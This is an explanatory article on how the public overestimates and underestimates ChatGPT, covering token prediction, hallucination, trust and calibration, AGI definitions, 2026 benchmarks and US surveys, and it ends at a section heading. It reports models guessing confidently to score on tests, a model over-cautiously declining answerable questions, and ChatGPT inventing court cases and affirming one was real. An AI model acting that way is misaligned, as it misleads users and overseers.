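# Public overestimation of ChatGPT and the effect of scientific framing on trust in its answers

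## What chatbots do and what trusting them too much means

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed or spoken questions in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the company OpenAI released in November 2022. Since then, surveys and experiments have asked whether people credit chatbots with more knowledge or intelligence than they have. Some of this research concerns scientific framing, which means presenting an answer, or a whole AI system, with marks of science such as citations, figures, technical terms, research papers or test scores. These marks can be good evidence that an answer is right, but wrong answers can have them too. People can also trust chatbots too little. Someone who dismisses them out of hand misses correct answers, and the systems of late 2026 give many more of those than the ChatGPT of 2022 did.

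### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers, called weights, are set during training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust the weights so that it predicts each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Given any stretch of text, the model returns a probability for every token that might come next, rather than looking up a stored reply. After "Cooked rice keeps in the fridge for", it might give "three" and "four" high probabilities and "ten" a low one. To write a reply, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete.

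Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text but may not answer questions usefully. OpenAI (2022) described in its launch post for ChatGPT how it trained the model further. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the company trained the model on them. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, which estimates how highly people would rate a reply, and adjusted the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The psychologist Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this stage changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter over them.

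Current products can search the web and add what they find to the text the model works from before it generates a reply. Many also have the model write out long intermediate working before its final answer. All of this still runs on token prediction, as the slogan "just autocomplete" suggests, but Lin argues that the slogan leaves out how much the surrounding system matters. On a test called FreshQA, search results raised the factual accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 32.6 to 49.0% over the same model without them. PaperQA2, a program that finds and reads whole scientific papers, reached 85.2% precision on questions about the research literature, against 73.8% for PhD-level experts who had the internet and up to a week per question set. Whether the public overestimates ChatGPT therefore depends on the version. The name covers a 2022 model with no web access and later products that search, so a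 belief that was false of one may be true of another.

### Why a false answer can read as well as a true one

Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false or invented statement that a chatbot presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article from September 2025, explains why large models still get facts wrong even though they rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket open. The text used in pretraining isn't labeled true or false. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur constantly, so the model learns them almost perfectly. An obscure person's date of birth follows no pattern, and if it appears only once in the training text, or never, the model has little basis for predicting it. It will still produce a well-formed date. "Rice keeps for four days" and "rice keeps for ten days" are equally good English, so a reader can't judge whether the number is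 right from how well the sentence is written.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues formally that when a model cannot classify statements as correct or incorrect, statistical pressure in training will produce errors. According to the paper, this holds even if the training text contains no mistakes, and it also applies to models that reason at length or search. The paper also argues that developers who tune their models to common tests end up with models that guess. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero.

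Human ratings can also encourage a model to invent answers. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that its reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" and that trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters also often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a plausible invention can earn more reward than an admission of ignorance. When OpenAI trained its model to be more cautious, the model began declining questions that it could answer correctly.

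Sources disagree about how far developers can fix hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. The proof doesn't give a rate of hallucination, so it is weak evidence about ordinary questions. The same paper cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false items, meaning that the probabilities they assign roughly match how often they are right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, by contrast, describes models as systematically overestimating their own correctness. Both could be true if models contain a usable signal of doubt that doesn't reach the wording of their answers, which is all the user sees.

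### Trust, reliance, calibration and discrimination

Suppose a home cook asks a chatbot ten questions about storing food and gets eight right answers and two wrong ones. One of the wrong answers is that cooked rice keeps in the fridge for ten days.

Trust is how far a person believes an answer, or the chatbot in general, to be correct. Researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating. Some define trust more broadly. *When the source is a bot* (Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, 2026) describes trust in AI as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects the system to be benevolent, honest and functional. Reliance is acting on an answer, and overreliance is acting on a wrong one, such as eating eight-day-old rice because the chatbot said it was safe. Trust and reliance often occur together, but not always. Someone may half-doubt the answer and eat the rice anyway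 because there is nothing else in the house, and a survey of opinions would not record that reliance.

She can also trust the chatbot too little, for example by throwing out a hard cheese after it correctly tells her the cheese is still good. Doctors may have done something similar in a 2024 trial that Lin recounts. Those with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those with conventional resources, a statistically insignificant difference, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. Either the doctors set good answers aside or they did not ask in a way that produced them; the scores do not show which. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI wrote a synthesis. Those doctors reached 82 to 85% accuracy, against 75% with conventional resources.

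Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated person is 80% confident in each of a set of answers, 80% of them are right. If the cook is 80% confident in each of her ten answers, her calibration is perfect, because eight of them are right. But she still doesn't know which two to doubt, so she eats the rice.

She lacks discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever her overall level of trust. If she had instead given 70% to each right answer and 50% to each wrong one, her average confidence of 66% would be too low for a chatbot that is right eight times in ten, but every right answer would rank above every wrong one. Researchers have standard formulas for calibration and discrimination, and they need both because a remedy can improve one and damage the other. A blanket warning that chatbots make mistakes might lower the cook's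 confidence in every answer from 80% to 60%. That would worsen her calibration and leave her as confident in the rice answer as in the other nine.

### What people expect of machines

Psychologists studied misplaced trust in machines before chatbots were common. One of their ideas that recurs in newer work is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) quotes the usual definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a cook who would check a neighbour's advice about rice might follow a chatbot's without checking it.

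The machine heuristic could explain her behaviour. It is the mental shortcut of believing that something is probably accurate and unbiased because a machine produced it. *Machine heuristic* (2024) reports three surveys, with 1,129 respondents in all, that produced a seven-item scale for measuring how strongly a person holds this belief. Respondents' labels for machines included "expert" and "fair", but also "rigid" and "superfluous".

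The shortcut has a negative counterpart, the assumption that machines cannot make nuanced, subjective judgements. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) examined who applies which assumption to automated content moderation, the screening of online posts. People who distrusted other humans tended to think better of machines, and political ideology and fear of AI also helped predict people's responses. Trust also depends on the task. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, which covers two German surveys, discusses the machine heuristic alongside algorithm aversion, the preference for a human when a task is subjective or moral. The same person might therefore trust a chatbot too much about rice and too little about a family quarrel.

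Much of this evidence comes from moderation systems and other automated tools and may not apply to chatbots, but some evidence suggests that it does. In the summer of 2023, Dabran-Zivan and colleagues watched 30 adults aged 18 to 39 work through science-related questions with Microsoft's Bing-Chat and with Google Search. Many participants assumed that the chatbot was inherently correct. To check an answer, they often asked whether it summarised its sources faithfully, not whether independent sources agreed. Thirty interviews can show that some people do this, but not how common it is.

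The positive heuristic may also suit chatbots badly. *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI* describes "mechanical objectivity" as the ideal that outcomes follow from standard rules, without personal judgement. A pocket calculator meets that ideal, but a chatbot has learned from human writing and human preferences, and it usually picks its words partly by chance. In 2022 OpenAI noted that ChatGPT might claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the question was rephrased.

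### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

People read understanding into conversational programs long before the programs could do much. Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in the user's sentence and applied a template. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains how the words "I am" in a complaint of unhappiness could trigger "How long have you been", followed by the rest of the user's sentence with the pronouns swapped. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can ask about a subject, such as boats, without seeming ignorant of it. He observed that users supplied the knowledge and insight themselves and then credited them to the program.

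Weizenbaum reported that some of his subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, and he saw a danger in how easily a program could keep up an illusion of understanding. He gave no count of these subjects and asked what experimental design would make the observation rigorous, so the 1966 paper is more testimony than measurement. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, as quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he was startled by "how quickly and how very deeply" people became emotionally involved with the program. A lecture summary from the University of St Andrews lists other reactions that shocked him: users wanted to talk to ELIZA in private, therapists proposed automated therapy, and some people believed that the program had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language.

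This habit is known as the "ELIZA effect", which Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. Believing a modern chatbot is often reasonable because it answers a great many questions correctly, whereas ELIZA held almost no information about the world, so nearly any belief in its knowledge was a mistake. Freire and colleagues point out that better performance could strengthen the effect, since sustained, sensible conversation gives the user fewer chances to notice gaps in the program's understanding.

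OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview, and it gained a million users in days, according to Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...*. The launch post acknowledged that the program sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". About a week and a half later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman posted a blunter warning on Twitter, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO admits ChatGPT risks* reproduced. He wrote that ChatGPT had severe limits but did some things well enough to give "a misleading impression of greatness", and that people should not yet rely on it for anything important. The Decoder's *OpenAI founder warns against ChatGPT use for important things* said the warning might reflect some false modesty or management of expectations, but judged it true. Altman was describing ChatGPT as it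 was in 2022, and his warning is not a verdict on its successors.

### Framing the answer and framing the system

Altman's remark was about the system as a whole. Scientific framing can apply at that level or within a single answer, through cues such as a citation, a percentage or a technical term. Seymour and colleagues watched 20 students from one university use the Copilot chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made answers seem more trustworthy, and the participants did not feel a need to check them.

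Framing of the system covers what people hear about the chatbot apart from any particular answer, such as an exam score in a headline, a research paper or a company's claim to be near artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at a human level). Ordinary verbs also frame the system. Freire and colleagues observe that "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts the program as a speaker with intentions.

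The two kinds of framing should affect the cook differently. A headline about an exam score is likely to raise her trust in all ten answers, including the two wrong ones, because it contains no information about rice. A citation under the rice answer also raises her trust if she only notices it. But if she opens it and the linked page gives four days instead of ten, she has found one of the two answers she should doubt.

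## Deciding what counts as overestimating a chatbot

After reading a headline about an exam score, the home cook might conclude that her chatbot is as intelligent as a person, that its advice on rice is reliable, that it looks up its answers, or that something inside it understands her. People often treat these four beliefs as one, but she could be right about one and wrong about another. For example, a reference book can give reliable answers without being intelligent, and an intelligent friend can be wrong about rice.

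To call one of these beliefs an overestimate or an underestimate, a researcher needs evidence that the system performs worse or better than the belief implies.

| Belief | Evidence that it is too high | Evidence that it is too low | Agreed test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is generally intelligent | It fails at mental tasks that most adults manage | It succeeds at many unfamiliar tasks that the person thought beyond it | No, because definitions differ |
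| Its answers are reliable | It is wrong more often than the person expects | It is wrong less often than the person expects | Yes, for questions with known answers, but results apply only to similar questions and the version tested |
| It works in a certain way, such as by looking answers up | It had no search tool, or did not use it | It searched or calculated, and the person thinks it only recites | Largely, from the product's design and its record of searches |
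| It has a mind | None that researchers generally accept | None that researchers generally accept | No |

### How a chatbot works and whether it has a mind

Beliefs about how a chatbot works are often the easiest to judge right or wrong, because its developers know what they built. Anyone who thought in 2022 that ChatGPT looked up its answers was mistaken, since it had no web access. Current products search for some answers and not others, so the cook has to check each time whether hers lists any pages it opened. People also underestimate chatbots when they assume that a program trained to predict words can only repeat stored sentences. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports a counter-argument from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that predicting the next word well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

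Knowing how a chatbot works also makes some of its odd failures less surprising. For WIRED's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023), a reporter asked GPT-4 for ten six-letter words with "k" as the third letter. The list included "Skater" and "Market". When the reporter asked which words broke the rule, the chatbot's answer included "Inkjet" and "Hikers", which follow it. A model that handles text in tokens rather than letter by letter can write fluent English and still be poor at spelling puzzles.

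A survey can count the people who attribute feelings to ChatGPT, but a researcher can't mark their answers wrong as she would a wrong date, because whether a chatbot has a mind is disputed. In the same article, the computer scientist Noah Smith called consciousness a hotly debated topic even without considering machines. Some related beliefs can be tested, though. If the cook thinks the chatbot remembers last week's conversation about rice, she can ask it what she said.

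### Definitions of general intelligence

In OpenAI's charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Under this definition, a system could become AGI, or stop being AGI, because the labour market changed.

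Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework, from 2023, replaces the yes-or-no question with two scales, which AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes as the breadth of a system's abilities and its level of performance. The performance levels run from "emerging", about the standard of an unskilled person, through "competent", at least that of the median skilled adult, up to "superhuman". Google DeepMind's researchers classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as "emerging AGI". By their scheme, someone could correctly call it a weak general intelligence but would be overestimating it by thinking it matched skilled adults in every area.

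Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask whether an AI can match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, adapt the tests psychologists use on people, and give each ability 10% of the total score, with 100% meaning AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

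GPT-5's overall score was more than double GPT-4's, but the breakdown is more informative than the totals. Both models scored 4 out of 10 for retrieving what they knew, the category that includes avoiding hallucinations and matters most for the rice answer. Neither scored any points for storing new long-term memories. The mathematics score rose from 4 to the full 10, and the score for reasoning about new problems rose from 0 to 7. Later models would probably score higher than GPT-5, so its 57% is a poor guide to what a chatbot can do in December 2026.

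*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a paper from June 2026, credits this approach with fixing its ten categories in advance, so that a system cannot pass by excelling at a favourable few. The paper also notes that the definition leaves open whether a system that performs only when prompted should count. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that cannot retain new information from one session to the next loses only 10 points, so it could still score 90%.

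ARC Prize, a foundation that sets puzzle tests for AI, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition leaves out stored knowledge.

### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and said elsewhere that he personally thought "we're there". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took the reply as a sign that AGI had become a marketing term. Days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major OpenAI partner, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society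 points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold.

Agüera y Arcas puts the arrival years earlier. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser illustrates the difference between generality and skill with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Someone can therefore accept that language models are general without believing that a chatbot is good at any particular task.

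Brockman pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize first ran GPT-6 Astra in a standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) that let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7%. With a harness that also preserved the model's reasoning between steps, it scored 99.9%. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

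*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the setup for the higher figure. That is a good reason not to quote 99.9% as the score of the model alone, but people use chatbots as whole products, which can include software that preserves reasoning. The stronger objection is that the games test only some of what people mean by intelligence. ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a report by an independent testing firm, gives the model a score of 61 on a broad index of abilities, the same as OpenAI's previous model.

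People who deny that AGI has arrived give different reasons. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, expected people to find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. That prediction is testable, but Walsh named no such task in the interview. Johnson makes the more basic objection that nobody can judge whether a system is AGI without a stable definition. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term AGI before companies did, thinks a truly intelligent system should need far less text and computing power than today's models.

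The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, called Astra impressive but said the key unknown was how robust its abilities were. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) predicted that it would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also pointed to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet in 2024. They would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality, and as far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet managed one. He published these views on launch day and described them as very tentative.

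Researchers can't mark survey answers about whether ChatGPT "is AGI" as right or wrong unless the survey defines AGI. The question "Can ChatGPT remember something you taught it last month?" would be easier to score.

### How often the answers are wrong in late 2026

Reliability is easier to measure than intelligence, although one number can't cover every kind of question. Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience benchmark tests factual knowledge and lets models decline to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second for accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Yet on the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of declining. The firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus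 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", but it is a share of the questions the model doesn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The one with a 59% rate gives about 24 wrong answers to the other 40 and declines 16, so more than a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong. The one with a 4% rate gives about two wrong answers and declines 38. A user can rely on the second model far more, although both give the same number of correct answers.

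The questions are also harder than most of what people ask. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, it removed "saturated" questions, which no longer separated strong models from weak ones. In the firm's overall index, accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%, so a model can rank near the top and still guess often.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, chose questions closer to daily life. For its October 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. It scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy. Fact checkers marked by hand repeated responses to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support.

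The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. But some presented outdated policies or figures as current. Several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which could mislead someone about a right or a benefit. One model failed to give a coherent answer. As the report's title suggests, one good answer from a chatbot is little evidence that its later answers will be good.

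News questions produced more errors. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, from May 2026, about 30% of all responses contained at least one factual error, such as a wrong date or number. ChatGPT had the lowest rate, about 9%, while Gemini had 25%, Claude 41% and xAI's Grok 43%. Forum AI graded the responses with automated judges that it had calibrated against experts. These figures shouldn't be compared with those from AA-Omniscience, because the questions, model versions and definition of an error differ.

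Chatbots can do worse when a user asks them to check a picture or video. Full Fact found that Grok had mistaken footage of a fire in Glasgow for an incident in Tel Aviv.

### Two claims about ChatGPT, in 2022 and in 2026

Suppose one user claims that ChatGPT "can do expert-level mathematics" and another that "its factual answers need no checking".

Both claims were false in 2022. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4, a newer and stronger model than the one behind the first ChatGPT, only 4 of the 10 points for mathematics, on material ranging from arithmetic to calculus. An expert would find most of that material easy. OpenAI also acknowledged at launch that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but false answers.

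By December 2026 the mathematical claim was true of the best models. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a test of very difficult math problems. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a forecasting survey from August and September 2025, several participants noted that AI systems solved fewer than 10% of its problems. A year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4.

AI has also solved problems that had defeated mathematicians. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026)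 lists other results from the same ten days, including combinatorial conjectures that a 16-year-old student settled with AI tools on her laptop. People still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies, so it is safer to claim that AI can do expert-level mathematics than that it can replace mathematicians.

It also matters which system did the work. Within days of Brockman's remarks, OpenAI announced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what another did, and a user who reads about such a proof and then opens a free chatbot could make the same mistake.

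The claim that factual answers need no checking was still false in December 2026. A 59% rate of wrong answers on questions that a model can't get right is enough to refute it, and so are Full Fact's findings on outdated rules. Chatbots may do better at mathematics than at everyday questions partly because software can check proofs. Lean can reject a faulty proof, so a system can try many times and keep what passes, but no program can check advice about leftovers this way. Marcus expected Astra, like other recent models, to do best in fields where answers can be verified. The cook who reads about the Riemann hypothesis therefore has good reason to trust the chatbot with a proof that Lean has accepted, but little new reason to trust its advice about rice.

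### When people expect too little

Someone who decided in 2022 that ChatGPT couldn't do serious mathematics was right then, but would be wrong to believe it now. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, remarked in 2026 on a growing gap in understanding of AI capability. A standard for overestimation has to count underestimates as errors too, or blanket scepticism will pass as good judgement.

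People can also underestimate a chatbot's reliability. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot and people who used internet search. Both groups ended up believing more true statements and fewer false ones, to almost the same extent. Someone who avoids chatbots because they "just spread misinformation" is underestimating them on questions like these.

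Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares numerical forecasts from experts and the public, collected by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). On questions about capability, the two groups agreed in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. For example, experts' forecast for accuracy on very hard mathematics problems by 2030 was 25 percentage points higher than the public's.

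The median expert also expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the public. The *AI Index* gives the experts' figure as 80% in its highlights, but its main text and the project's paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), both give 18%.

These comparisons are weaker evidence of underestimation than they look, because a forecast is about the future. The cook could expect slow progress and still believe that today's chatbot is always right. Experts can also be wrong. In 2025 they gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The *AI Index* reports that the public gave higher odds than the experts, while LEAP reports that the groups' forecasts were largely similar. One expert in the survey wrote that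 current AI did not seem able to do this kind of creative mathematics.

By the end of November 2026, AI systems had produced proofs for two problems on the list, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. The experts' forecast may still have been careful, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But a researcher who used that forecast as the correct answer in 2025 would have marked a member of the public who said 50% as overestimating AI.

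## Surveying what the public believes about chatbots

Pollsters have asked Americans whether AI thinks better than people do, how chatbots produce their answers, how much to trust them and whether they can feel anything. Some of the results seem to contradict each other. In March 2026 only a fifth of adults thought they could trust AI's information most of the time, although half had used AI to research something. People may hold inconsistent beliefs, but the polls also reached different people and asked different questions. They covered only Americans, and people in other countries may answer differently.

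### Who answers, and what they think "AI" means

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) explains how the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, recruits its panel. Pew writes to a random sample of home addresses and invites the adult in each household whose birthday comes next. This produces a probability sample, in which almost everyone has a known chance of being invited, so Pew can calculate how far a result is likely to be off because of who happened to be selected. With about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is usually three or four percentage points either way.

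Other pollsters use opt-in panels of people who volunteer to take surveys. They weight the answers so that the sample matches the population in age, education, past votes and so on. Weighting can correct for too many graduates, but not for volunteers who are more interested in computers than other people of the same age and education. Probability samples have a related weakness, because most people ignore the invitation. The response rate for Pew's June 2026 survey was 3%, counting refusals and dropouts at every stage.

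The choice of sample can change the results a good deal. Verasight's *How people are using AI while trust lags* (2026) reports that 44% of the 1,000 adults it surveyed in April 2025 used ChatGPT. Verasight recruits partly from random addresses and partly through text messages and online targeting. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives Pew's figure for 2025 as 34%, even though Pew counted anyone who had ever used ChatGPT. A panel with more ChatGPT users will probably also report more trust in ChatGPT.

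Respondents also have to decide what "AI" means in a survey question. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Gottfried and colleagues report that about three in ten of the 5,119 respondents mentioned chatbots. About one in ten mentioned robots and science fiction, and roughly as many mentioned images and videos. Someone who says she doesn't trust "information from AI" may therefore be thinking of fake videos rather than ChatGPT.

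Surveys about ChatGPT should name it, because asking about "AI" can also make people's opinion of chatbots look higher than it is. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents to the 2023 AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey rated the ability of AIs in general to think analytically at 67 on a scale from 0 to 100. Another sample, questioned slightly later, rated large language models at 58.

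### Beliefs about intelligence

In July 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,110 adult citizens from its opt-in panel whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. Of these, 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same.

YouGov also asked respondents to compare AI with other kinds of people, and the answers suggest that many had no clear standard in mind. Those who rated AI above the average person outnumbered those who rated it below by 4 points. For the average college professor, the lead was 1 point. If people had a firm idea of how well AI thinks, the lead should have changed more when the comparison was with a professor. AI's lead over the average toddler was 45 points, so at least a quarter of respondents did not rate AI above a toddler. Perhaps some of them don't regard anything a computer does as thinking. Party loyalty also affected the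 answers. Democrats were much more likely to rate AI above Republicans than above Democrats, and Republicans did the reverse.

Questions about particular tasks are easier to interpret. On answering questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said AI is better than people and 18% said it is worse. The split was 33% to 28% on complex reasoning and 25% to 37% on creativity, so the public apparently doesn't see AI as equally good at everything. The factual result isn't clearly an overestimate, since a chatbot can answer questions on far more subjects than most people can, even if it sometimes invents an answer.

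Figures are higher when people compare a chatbot with themselves. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a probability survey of 500 language model users that the center commissioned in January 2025. Respondents compared the intelligence of the models they use with their own. The headline figure of 49% who said the models are smarter combines 26% who said a lot smarter and 23% who said a little smarter. Another 18% said about as smart, 20% said less smart and 14% didn't know.

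The 49% of users who called chatbots smarter than themselves may be right, so the figure doesn't show how many users overestimate chatbots. If a chatbot were as smart as the median user, half of its users would be right to call it smarter than themselves. To find out which users are wrong, a researcher would have to give them and the chatbot the same test. The survey also left out everyone who didn't use language models, about half of all adults at the time, so the figure doesn't represent the public.

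In mid-2023, Anthis and colleagues asked 1,099 adults how many years it would take for various kinds of AI to arrive. Excluding people who answered "never", the median estimate was two years for AGI and five years each for human-level AI and superintelligence. This order is odd because most definitions put AGI at about human level. The researchers had defined "large language models" but not AGI, so many respondents were probably guessing at an unfamiliar term. The two years ended in mid-2025, but without an agreed definition of AGI, nobody can say whether the forecast was too optimistic.

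### Beliefs about how chatbots work

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. Their report focused on attitudes to AI, but they published the full dataset. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the answers about how chatbots work.

The survey offered four explanations of what an AI is doing when it answers a question:

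| Explanation | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A human in the background writes the answer | 6% |

If everyone had guessed, about 25% would have chosen each of the four options. So perhaps few of the 28% who chose the correct answer knew it, but guessing cannot explain the 45% who chose the database. Experience with chatbots made little difference, as 27% of regular users chose word prediction and 44% chose the database.

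Steven Schwartz, a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, made the same mistake. He represented a passenger who was suing the airline Avianca in a federal court in New York, and used ChatGPT to look for earlier cases that would help. It supplied several that did not exist, with names, citations and extracts from judgments, and Schwartz's firm relied on them in a filing. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, it replied that it was. He told the court that he had taken ChatGPT for a kind of search engine and had not thought it could make cases up. In June 2023 the judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Search engines don't normally invent cases, so someone who believes that a chatbot looks things up has little reason to check that a case exists.

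By 2025 the database answer was less wrong than it had been for Schwartz, because some chatbots searched the web before replying. A user who had seen web pages listed under an answer might have chosen "looking up" as the nearest option, since none of the four options described a program that searches and then writes. A better question would include that option and ask about one named product, with its search tool specified as on or off.

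Mishra also reports that only 51% knew what it means for an AI to hallucinate. Another 21% thought it means that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it means that too many questions have overwhelmed the AI. People can know that ChatGPT gets things wrong without having met this use of "hallucinate", so the result doesn't establish Mishra's conclusion that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. Respondents who never use chatbots did slightly better on the question than those who do, 52% against 49%, but the gap is small enough to be chance. To learn whether people expect invented answers, a surveyor could ask whether a chatbot might name a book that doesn't exist.

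Mishra suspects that the belief in a database leads people to trust answers too much. That is plausible, and Schwartz is an example, but these figures don't show whether people who chose the database trust chatbots more than others do.

### How much people say they trust the answers

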